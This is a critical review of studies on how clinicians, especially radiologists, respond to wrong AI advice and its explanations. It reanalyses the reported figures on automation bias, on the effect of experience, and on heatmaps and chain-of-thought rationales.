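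Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It also lists the ten factors that most influenced each recommendation, such as a recent blood sugar reading, with the direction and size of each effect. In the main study, four junior clinicians with one to three years of experience and four senior ones with roughly four to six years chose doses for 40 patients. Their average error, measured against doses set by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units without help to 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the dose and its reasons. The improvement was significant for the juniors but not for the seniors.

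In ten more cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but shuffled the reasons, so that each factor appeared with another factor's effect. The list might, for example, have shown high blood sugar as a reason for less insulin. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled reasons could be true, even in a rare patient. The clinicians did not know the reasons had been shuffled. With the false reasons, the system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians did worst.

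The result shows at least that the clinicians read the reasons, because otherwise shuffling them would have made no difference. It is less clear whether they caught the fault. He and colleagues combined the dose's accuracy and the clinician's confidence into one score for the benefit, and their text gives no separate figures for the two. A clinician who believed the false reasons and moved to a worse dose would score badly, but so would one who responded as an auditor should, by seeing that the reasons were nonsense, keeping the recommended dose and feeling less sure of it.

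Even a change of dose is ambiguous, because a clinician who spots false reasons has good grounds to distrust the recommendation and may move away from a dose that happened to be right. Skilled auditing can therefore lower accuracy on a test that pairs right answers with wrong reasons. The juniors' poor results could mean that they lacked the knowledge to recognize the false reasons, or just that they relied on the reasons more, as their larger gains from the genuine ones suggest. With four people in each group and ten cases, chance could also account for much of the difference.

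The first version of the system often gave reasons that specialists considered wrong, so the researchers added medical rules to the procedure that generates the explanations. One rule stopped the list from showing a fall in blood sugar as a reason for more insulin. The share of reasons that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but the rules changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. This was an improvement if the original explanations misdescribed the model, but if the model really did respond to blood sugar in the wrong direction, the rules removed the only sign of it that a clinician could have caught.

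## How radiologists and other doctors respond to wrong advice

The insulin experiment compared only four junior clinicians with four senior ones. Larger studies have compared doctors with different amounts of training, but in most of them the faulty advice has a wrong answer as well as wrong reasons. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists, who were the only task experts in the study, and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine.

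Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays with a short patient history and some advice, which consisted of findings and a diagnosis. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each doctor. Each wrong diagnosis came with plausible findings that would support it if they were true. Some doctors believed the advice came from an AI system and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist, but all of it came from human experts. The doctors rated the advice, then either accepted the diagnosis (with or without a slight change) or rejected it and gave their own.

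| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the rating of advice when it was wrong (seven-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Fall in diagnostic accuracy when the advice was wrong | 40 points | 38 points |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |

When the advice was wrong, the radiologists' ratings of it fell more than twice as much as the other doctors' ratings, but the two groups' accuracy fell by about the same amount. The radiologists seem to have noticed more faults without acting on them, though much of this pattern comes from how the researchers scored accuracy.

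### Why accuracy fell equally in both groups

A diagnosis counted as correct if the doctor accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, even when the doctor's own alternative was also mistaken. A doctor who accepted everything would fall 100 points, from 100% with right advice to 0% with wrong advice. A doctor who decided by coin toss would score 50% with both and show no fall. The fall therefore depends on how readily doctors agree, and is a poor measure of how well they tell good advice from bad.

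The other figures in the table give a better estimate of that skill. Every doctor received two wrong diagnoses, so the radiologists must have rejected about 50% of them and the other doctors about 38%. Adding the falls in accuracy to these rates gives the share of right diagnoses that each group accepted, about 90% for the radiologists and 75% for the other doctors. The radiologists therefore rejected wrong advice about five times as often as right advice, while the other doctors did so only one and a half times as often. d′ is roughly 1.3 for the radiologists and 0.4 for the others, with similar criteria (0.65 and 0.50).

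Training in radiology therefore made a large difference, even though the radiologists still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. Some cases also depended on specific knowledge. Wrong advice caused many errors in two cases that tested areas where readers of chest films often miss disease, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. A doctor who did not know to check there had little reason to reject the advice.

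Gaube and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted who was susceptible to wrong advice, and found none. Two wrong diagnoses per person are probably too few to identify susceptible people. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both and 28% rejected both, close to the 25% expected for each if every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis.

### Doubts that don't change the decision

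Both groups' lower ratings for wrong advice could come entirely from doctors who noticed a fault and rejected the advice, so the ratings don't prove that the radiologists doubted advice they accepted. Suppose the radiologists rated advice 2.5 points lower whenever they rejected it and gave it their usual rating whenever they accepted it. Because they rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, its average rating would be about 1.0 point lower, which matches the result. Under the same assumption, the other doctors' average would be about 0.3 points lower for wrong advice, close to the actual 0.40.

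The doctors' response to the label on the advice is better evidence of a gap between opinion and action. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI system, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. The lower ratings reflected a general distrust of AI, though, and a radiologist can distrust AI without having found anything wrong with a particular diagnosis.

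Doctors in both groups also felt less confident in diagnoses that were wrong. Some may have partly noticed that the findings did not fit the film, while others may have found the case hard. As with Jabbour's clinicians, a follow-up could distinguish these explanations by having doctors mark which of the listed findings they can see before giving a diagnosis.

### Experience within one specialty

The two groups in Gaube's study came from different branches of medicine, whereas *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next, and saw a suggested category for each one, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists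 a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The system also displayed a heatmap, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

With correct suggestions, all three groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average. Dratsch told RSNA it was surprising that wrong suggestions affected such experienced radiologists at all.

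*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper contrast among trainees. Its participants were ten radiology residents in their first three years and ten in their last two, all of whom had completed a breast imaging rotation. They read 15 invented cases that described the images in words, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each resident saw only one version.

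Early residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong, down from 77.3%. When the patient had cancer, the share fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with reasonable ones (90.7%).

Two things can lower a reader's accuracy under wrong advice. The reader may follow the advice without checking it, or may check it and judge badly. A simple model separates them. Suppose a reader follows the advice unchecked in a share f of cases and otherwise makes an independent judgment, which is right with probability a. Then

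accuracy with right advice = f + (1 − f)a

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − f)a

The difference between the two is f, and dividing the second by 1 − f gives a. The table applies this calculation to all three studies.

| Study and readers | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Followed unchecked (f) | Own judgment right (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues: radiologists | 90% | 50% | 40% | 84% |
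| Gaube and colleagues: other doctors | 75% | 38% | 38% | 60% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 60% | 49% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 57% | 57% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82% | 46% | 37% | 72% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early residents | 77% | 45% | 32% | 67% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 91% | 89% | 1% | 91% |

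The last two columns are rough estimates. The model assumes that the cases with right and wrong advice were equally hard and that readers followed advice equally often on hard and easy cases, although people probably defer more when a case is hard. The values of a are also not comparable between studies, because Gaube's doctors only had to decide whether a diagnosis was right and would have scored 50% by guessing.

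Even so, the model suggests that experience can help in two separate ways. In all three studies, the readers with more training or experience were more accurate when they judged for themselves. In the two breast-imaging studies, they also followed less advice unchecked, whereas Gaube's radiologists followed as much unchecked as the other doctors did. The model also explains how all three of Dratsch's groups could score about 80% when the suggestions were correct. The inexperienced readers may have reached that score by copying the suggestions, since under the model they would be right only about half the time on their own.

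### False aneurysms and readers who did not shift

In one study, the most experienced readers' judgments did not shift on average. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers examine 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries with and without commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The two readings were at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel.

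Three of the readers were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. Without the software, they rated 63% of the harmless spots as certainly not an aneurysm, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for three board-certified radiologists and stayed at 63% for three specialists in brain imaging.

The residents had usually reached the right conclusion on their own, so the main effect was to make them less confident in a correct judgment. Part of this is arithmetic, since a reader who starts at the bottom of a scale can only move up. But the specialists started at the same 63% and did not move overall. The software also helped the residents, who found 69% of the true aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

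The specialists' result is encouraging, but it comes from only three people and 30 ratings, so three changed ratings would have moved the figure by ten points. Accuracy in Dratsch's most experienced group fell by about 37 points, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

### Why experience protects readers in some studies and not others

The number of readers could explain part of the disagreement, but the kind of error probably matters more. When software marks a harmless loop in an artery, the radiologist knows exactly where to look, and a specialist can recognise the loop. A wrong BI-RADS category gives a reader less to check. The image may contain a real abnormality, and the question is then how worrying it is, so even a reader with good judgment can convince themselves that an adjacent category is correct.

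The advanced residents had the easiest conditions. The written cases listed the relevant findings, so the residents didn't have to spot anything on an image, and the wrong risk estimates were far from the right ones. A resident who had recently learned which findings call for a biopsy could see that a low estimate made no sense. This may explain why the residents resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch's radiologists with more than 15 years of experience. For the same reason, the result is little evidence of how they would do with real mammograms.

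Studies also differ in whether readers commit to an answer before they see the advice. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) first interpreted radiographic examinations alone and then saw heatmaps and the AI's decision. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. Accuracy therefore differed by 18 points between right and wrong advice, or 23 for students, compared with 37 to 60 in Dratsch's experiment. The tasks were also different, so answering first may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

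*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) also collected unaided answers from 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned correct first judgments at a rate of 7%. Experts with more professional experience depended less on the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

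The strongest evidence against a protective effect of experience comes from *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which analysed data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging, previous use of AI and accuracy without help all failed to predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from the AI.

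AI predictions within 20 points of the truth on a 100-point scale reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. Predictions more than 80 points off were rare, but they increased the radiologists' error by 16.8 points.

These results conflict with the mammography study less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues tested whether experience was related to the net effect of all the AI's predictions, most of which were good. A veteran who ignores the AI gains less from its good predictions and loses less from its bad ones than a beginner who follows it. The net effect could be the same for both, even though the veteran catches many more errors. In addition, all 140 participants were radiologists, so the study could not make Gaube's comparison between radiologists and other doctors.

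Yu and colleagues also found a statistical problem that may have misled earlier researchers. A radiologist who does badly on some cases through bad luck will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without AI. If researchers measure skill and improvement on the same cases, weak readers will seem to benefit most from AI. Yu and colleagues saw this pattern clearly when they used the same cases for both measurements, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases. The studies of mammograms and aneurysms are less exposed to this problem because they grouped readers by experience, not by their scores.

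All these experiments contained more errors than doctors should meet in practice. A quarter of the advice was wrong in Gaube's study, as was 30% in Dratsch's main set, and half of the aneurysm scans had a false mark. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that Dratsch's readers used a simulated system and that their decisions had no consequences for patients. It's unclear which way these differences bias the results. Readers who keep seeing errors may grow suspicious, and would then follow a more reliable system even more often. But radiologists responsible for a real patient may look more carefully than volunteers do.

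Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not fully protect doctors either. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial in which all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those shown language model suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those shown unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

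In most of these experiments, the advice contained a false statement that a knowledgeable reader could reject. When an AI system misses a cancer, however, it marks nothing, and the reader has to find the cancer without a prompt. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases that it had wrongly marked.

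On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked around less, making 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second instead of 0.47. These readers had found most of the same cancers six weeks earlier, so they had the necessary knowledge, but it could not help them in parts of the image they did not examine.

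The eye-tracking data do not establish Pesapane's conclusion, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that readers missed cancers because they searched less. In a 25-second reading, the median for cases without marks according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the number of fixations would have fallen by less than one. Such a small drop could explain the missed cancers only if it mostly affected the areas where the cancers were. An average over the whole reading also cannot show whether readers never looked at the cancer or looked and dismissed it.

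When the AI marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with only 21% when they read them without the AI. If they had simply obeyed the AI, they would have recalled more healthy women for further tests. In one example from AuntMinnie, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it displayed three false marks.

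The readers may have found fewer cancers on their own and raised fewer false alarms because they used the marks as a list of places to check, judged those places well and searched less elsewhere. Or they may have become more reluctant to recall women in the second round. Every reader worked without the AI first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of seeing the cases again.

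A narrower search does no harm if the marks are usually right. In the eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without another commercial system. With it, they spent more time on the lesions and looked at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%), but Hall (2025) reported no difference in sensitivity or specificity. The danger is in the cases the AI misses. In Taib's study, the same experienced readers did better with the AI when it made false marks and much worse when it missed cancers, so a difference in expertise between groups cannot explain the contrast.

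### Following up a finding the reader doubts

A radiologist may look at the right place, recognise that the AI is wrong and still act as if it were right. Two of the nine readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that the doctors who order the scans become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

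Their legal worry has some basis. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be at greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable too. But a needless MRI scan costs money and causes worry, while a missed aneurysm can kill, so a radiologist who thinks an aneurysm is unlikely can still reasonably order the scan. The readers in Kim and colleagues' study overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm was the worse mistake.

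The readers in that study rated each marked spot and recommended what to do about it, so we can check whether they ordered scans for spots they had ruled out. The table covers the harmless spots that the software marked, with 30 readings in each group. A spot counts as not ruled out if the reader rated it anything other than "certainly not present".

| Readers | Not ruled out, without AI | Follow-up, without AI | Not ruled out, with AI | Follow-up, with AI |
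|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 10 | 23 | 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 12 | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9 |

The number of follow-ups never exceeded the number of spots that the readers had not ruled out. These are totals, so readers may have ordered scans for a few spots they had ruled out, but there is no sign that they did so often. Readers at every level seem to have followed up nearly every spot they could not rule out. The inexperienced readers ordered more scans with the AI because its marks had left them less certain, while the specialists, whose certainty did not change, ordered slightly fewer.

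## Whether explanations help radiology readers see the error

An explanation can help an auditor catch a wrong answer if it reveals something that the answer alone does not. If the heatmap for a pneumonia diagnosis highlights the patient's shoulder, something has probably gone wrong in the diagnosis. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, leaving the auditor worse off than with no explanation. To find out which happens, researchers have to show people answers, some of them wrong, with and without explanations.

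Kayser and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays alongside an AI's diagnosis. Each participant read 20 X-rays with only the diagnosis, 20 with a heatmap as well, 20 with a written rationale and 20 with both, with the four formats in random order. For each X-ray, the participant said whether the condition the AI suggested was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

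The researchers sorted the cases by whether the diagnosis was right and whether the explanation scored in the upper or lower half for correctness. A wrong diagnosis can have a correct explanation in this scheme. When the AI wrongly suggested pneumonia, for example, the three radiologists who rated the explanations judged how well each one picked out findings relevant to pneumonia. An explanation that pointed to a real shadow on the lung could score well even if something else had caused the shadow.

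| Type of case | Diagnosis | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct | The AI suggests atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) and explains it badly |
| Confusing | Right | Less correct | The AI recognises aspiration (food or fluid breathed into the lungs) but explains it badly |
| Misleading | Wrong | More correct | The AI suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) and explains it well |
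| Convincing | Right | More correct | The AI recognises pneumonia and explains it well |

In the atelectasis case, participants did better with the poor explanations than with the diagnosis alone. Someone who knows what a collapsed lung looks like can see that the evidence is missing and conclude that the diagnosis is probably wrong. The same reasoning leads to a mistake in the aspiration case, where the evidence was also poor but the diagnosis was right. In that case, participants who saw an explanation were less accurate than those who saw none.

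The haemorrhage case is the hardest for an auditor. Blood in the air sacs looks much like fluid or infection on a chest film, so the findings in the explanation can be real even if haemorrhage didn't cause them. A doctor who checks each finding against the film will see no error, and can catch the misdiagnosis only by thinking of another disease that explains the findings better. Participants who saw explanations agreed with this wrong diagnosis more often. In the pneumonia case, all the evidence supported the same diagnosis and accuracy was high, especially with the written rationale.

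### Written rationales made people agree more

Accuracy across all the films did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. With wrong advice, participants who saw only a rationale did 6.2 points worse than those who saw only a heatmap and 7.3 points worse than those who saw both. In misleading cases, participants who saw only a rationale were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation.

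In confusing cases the rationale had the opposite effect. Participants who saw only a rationale did 6.6 points better than those who saw a heatmap and 5.7 points better than those who saw both, because a poor rationale steered them away from a right diagnosis less than a poor heatmap did. This looks more like a change in how readily people agreed with the AI than in how well they could tell whether it was right. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time when it gave only a rationale, compared with 63.8% on average in the other conditions, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

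Participants paid more attention to whether a heatmap was correct. In misleading and confusing cases, where the quality of the explanation was a bad guide to the diagnosis, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. In revealing and convincing cases, where it was a good guide, participants who saw both a heatmap and a rationale were right about 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a heatmap alone and 76.5% for a rationale alone. The paper reports the advantage of the combination over no explanation as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another. This advantage remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some of the other effects did not.

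The benefit of an explanation therefore depends on how often each type of case occurs, which depends on the model, not the reader. Kayser and colleagues chose their films to include plenty of explanations at every level of quality. Before this selection, wrong diagnoses tended to have much worse explanations than right ones, so revealing cases may be more common in practice than in the experiment. The experiment also had only about 24 films with wrong advice, so for any one kind of explanation, at least one of the two groups, revealing or misleading, had no more than 12 films.

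Participants' ratings suggest that a bad heatmap sometimes served as a warning. When participants correctly rejected the AI's diagnosis, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful. Their ratings of rationales showed no such pattern, although they preferred rationales overall. They also did not slow down when an explanation was poor, though they might have if they had noticed a conflict and stopped to resolve it.

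Checking a heatmap may take less knowledge than checking a written rationale. Anyone who has learned to read a chest film can see that the colour is outside the lungs. A reader checking a sentence about mild congestion of the blood vessels must be able to recognise mild congestion, and these participants were not radiologists. If this is the reason, specialists should be better at spotting poor rationales.

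The study's main analysis cannot test that idea because it does not compare participants by training. It does estimate that they differed little in skill. On a film where the average participant had a 75% chance of being right, someone one standard deviation more skilled would have had a 79% chance. A film one standard deviation easier would have raised the average participant's chance to 84%. Everyone had to pass a three-film quiz to take part, which probably removed the weakest readers.

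### Marked regions and typical examples

In 2022, a team from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland did include specialists. Their 220 physicians were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, though 166 of the 220 were still residents. The team reused the eight chest X-rays from the 2021 comparison of radiologists with other doctors, again giving right advice for six and wrong advice for two. Each physician examined the X-ray first, then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system.

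About half the physicians received advice with boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a prototype image, a typical film of the suggested disease, next to their patient's film.

| | Marked regions | Prototype images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
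| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Accuracy when the advice was wrong was lower than in the 2021 experiment, but here doctors had to give the right diagnosis, not just reject the wrong one.

When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two kinds of explanation was small and could easily be chance. Treating the 429 readings as independent gives a 95% interval from about 6 points in favour of marked regions to 11 points in favour of prototypes, which is wide enough to include a difference that would matter in a hospital. We also can't tell whether either explanation was better than none, because every physician saw one or the other.

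The team also measured simple trust, its term for how quickly a physician moved towards the AI's advice or away from it. Radiologists and other doctors both accepted advice faster when it came with marked regions, whether the advice was right or wrong. The team interpreted this as reliance without checking. However, a box on a film the physician has already examined takes less time to look at than a second film. A physician who checked both kinds of explanation equally carefully would still finish sooner with the box, and would score as more trusting.

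Training made a clearer difference to how doctors rated the advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.23 points less useful than right advice, compared with 0.39 points for the other doctors. The 2021 experiment had found a similar gap in the ratings.

When the advice was right, training also affected which explanation worked better. The non-radiologists did better with marked regions than with a prototype image only when the AI reported confidence of 80% or more, and the radiologists only when it reported less. The team suggests that high confidence swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of a prototype image shown with low confidence. Being easily swayed raises accuracy when the advice is right, so this result doesn't show who would have caught an error.

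The boxes and prototypes are also limited as evidence about error detection because three radiologists made them to imitate a good AI system. These explanations could not contain the kind of oddity that reveals a real model's faulty reasoning, such as a box around a hospital's marker. The experiment therefore tested whether doctors would notice that a sensible-looking region did not support the diagnosis, but not whether they would notice that a model had relied on the wrong part of the image.

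### A gain that required only agreement

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared advice with and without an explanation. The participants were 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with written findings and a diagnosis, and for half of them arrows on the film pointed to the evidence. Two cases had no usable arrows, so the analysis covers the other six.

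The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). The paper's title reflects the first result. But all the advice in the experiment was correct, so doctors were scored as accurate when they agreed with it. Arrows that made doctors agree with any advice, right or wrong, would have produced the same gain. Gaube and colleagues deliberately used correct advice to test an ideal case, and they expected that their participants would also have failed to reject wrong advice.

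The evidence that non-radiologists benefit more is weak even when the advice is right. The gain was significant in one group and not in the other, but that doesn't mean the two gains differ significantly. The paper's statistical model doesn't test for this difference, because it has no term for whether the effect of arrows depends on training. The published figures allow a rough test. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 points for the non-radiologists and 2.2 for the radiologists. The difference between the two gains is 2.25 points, with a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.6, so its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 9.

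The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI, they agreed with the right diagnosis 94.6% of the time. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that this high rate may have hidden a benefit, and on the hardest film the arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably.

### Heatmaps that arrive before the diagnosis

When readers see an explanation and a diagnosis together, it is hard to know which one changed their minds. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* introduced them one at a time. In the study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) looked for injuries and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They answered first without help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

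| | No AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmap alone did little to improve accuracy. When the AI was right, almost all the improvement came after readers saw its verdict, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell before they saw it. On films with an abnormality, the students' accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 50.7% after they saw the heatmap. Students also said more often than radiographers that the heatmap had changed their minds (23.5% compared with 14.3%).

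However, this tests the heatmap only as a hint. Participants didn't yet know the AI's conclusion, so they couldn't check whether the coloured area supported it. Colour over a normal wrist bone reveals a mistake only if the reader knows the AI diagnosed a fracture there.

The setting was also unlike a hospital's. Each participant saw only three examinations, and 43% of participants used a mobile phone while 3% used a diagnostic workstation. The answer was always yes or no, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy, and several figures in the table are close to that.

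### Heatmaps that halved automation bias

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, found a far larger benefit from heatmaps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with an AI system's suggested category, and with both the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers had moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category without telling the radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when the altered suggestion appeared before the radiologist had decided, it led to a biased decision in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

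In other cases, the radiologists decided before seeing the altered suggestion. The rates were almost the same as when they saw the suggestion before deciding, at 33.9% without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. Deciding first therefore gave these readers very little protection.

Heatmaps reduced automation bias most among the least experienced radiologists, whose rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. The rate among the most experienced fell from 30.0% to about 17%. Each percentage comes from only 60 readings by two radiologists. The juniors made 13 fewer biased decisions with heatmaps and the seniors about 8 fewer, a difference of about five readings. Relative to their starting rates, the two groups improved by similar amounts.

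The order of the phases could also explain the whole effect. The heatmaps came last, with at least a month between phases. Before seeing a heatmap, the radiologists had read each mammogram twice and had worked with an AI whose suggestions were often a category off. They may have learned to distrust it or become better at reading these particular films, and either would reduce automation bias without the heatmaps. Half the readers should have had the heatmaps in the second phase and the other half in the third, to separate the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of the order.

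The way the researchers planted the errors could also have made them easier to see. Grad-CAM computes a heatmap from the network's own calculations, but the researchers altered the network's suggestion afterwards. Suppose the network placed a suspicious mass in a high category, and the researchers showed the radiologist a lower one. Unless they also changed the heatmap, it would still show the network's evidence for the original category, and the radiologist could notice a strongly coloured mass next to a reassuring suggestion. With a real error, the heatmap and the wrong category come from the same faulty calculation, so there may be no such mismatch.

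It isn't clear how much a radiologist could learn from that mismatch. A heatmap mainly shows where the network's evidence is, and neighbouring categories often concern the same spot. Software also commonly rescales the colours so that the most important area is red even when the evidence is weak. The order of the phases is therefore the more likely explanation for a reduction as large as one half. In Jabbour's much larger randomized experiment, heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians had lost because of the biased models.

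Other favourable results have similar problems. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists reached an accuracy of 96.7% without heatmaps and 99.9% with them. But they always saw the scans without heatmaps first, and the heatmaps generally marked the tumours correctly. In the mammography pilot *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand over the area most likely to be diseased. Such a heatmap reflects the radiologist's judgment, so it could help a reader reject a wrong suggestion in a way that a faulty model's heatmap could not. Other studies could copy the pilot's method of making readers click a button to see the heatmap, which let the researchers record whether readers looked at it and for how long.

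*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. Explanations based on examples or named concepts looked better in several studies. The Johns Hopkins experiment fits poorly with the finding about examples, because its prototype images are a form of example and gave no detectable advantage over marked regions when the advice was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues also rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the mammography experiment with six readers and the CT study with three.

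### Radiologists who read a chain of thought

A chain of thought should give a specialist more to check than a heatmap does. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

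The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to one of four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format. The standard output was a single diagnosis with little or no justification. The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, with a short reason for each. The third format was a diagnosis with a chain of thought. In the table, following a diagnosis means giving the model's diagnosis or the first one on its list. Where there are two percentages, they come from cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

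| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 80% |
| Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25.0% and 30.6% | 63.3% and 80.0% | 30.4% (all explanations incorrect) |
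| Followed a right diagnosis | 90.1% and 81.2% | 87.7% and 75.0% | 90.8% and 94.0% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought worked because it helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when the chain of thought is compared with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses when they could read the reasoning, and about as many when they saw little more than the diagnosis, even though the reasoning gave them more statements to check.

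The gain came from right diagnoses that radiologists accepted rather than wrong ones they replaced. The model was right in 80% of cases with a chain of thought and 75% with the standard output. The published percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists accepted about 92% of the right diagnoses in the first format and 89% in the second. Accepted right diagnoses therefore made up about 74% of all answers with a chain of thought (0.80 × 0.92) and 67% with the standard output (0.75 × 0.89).

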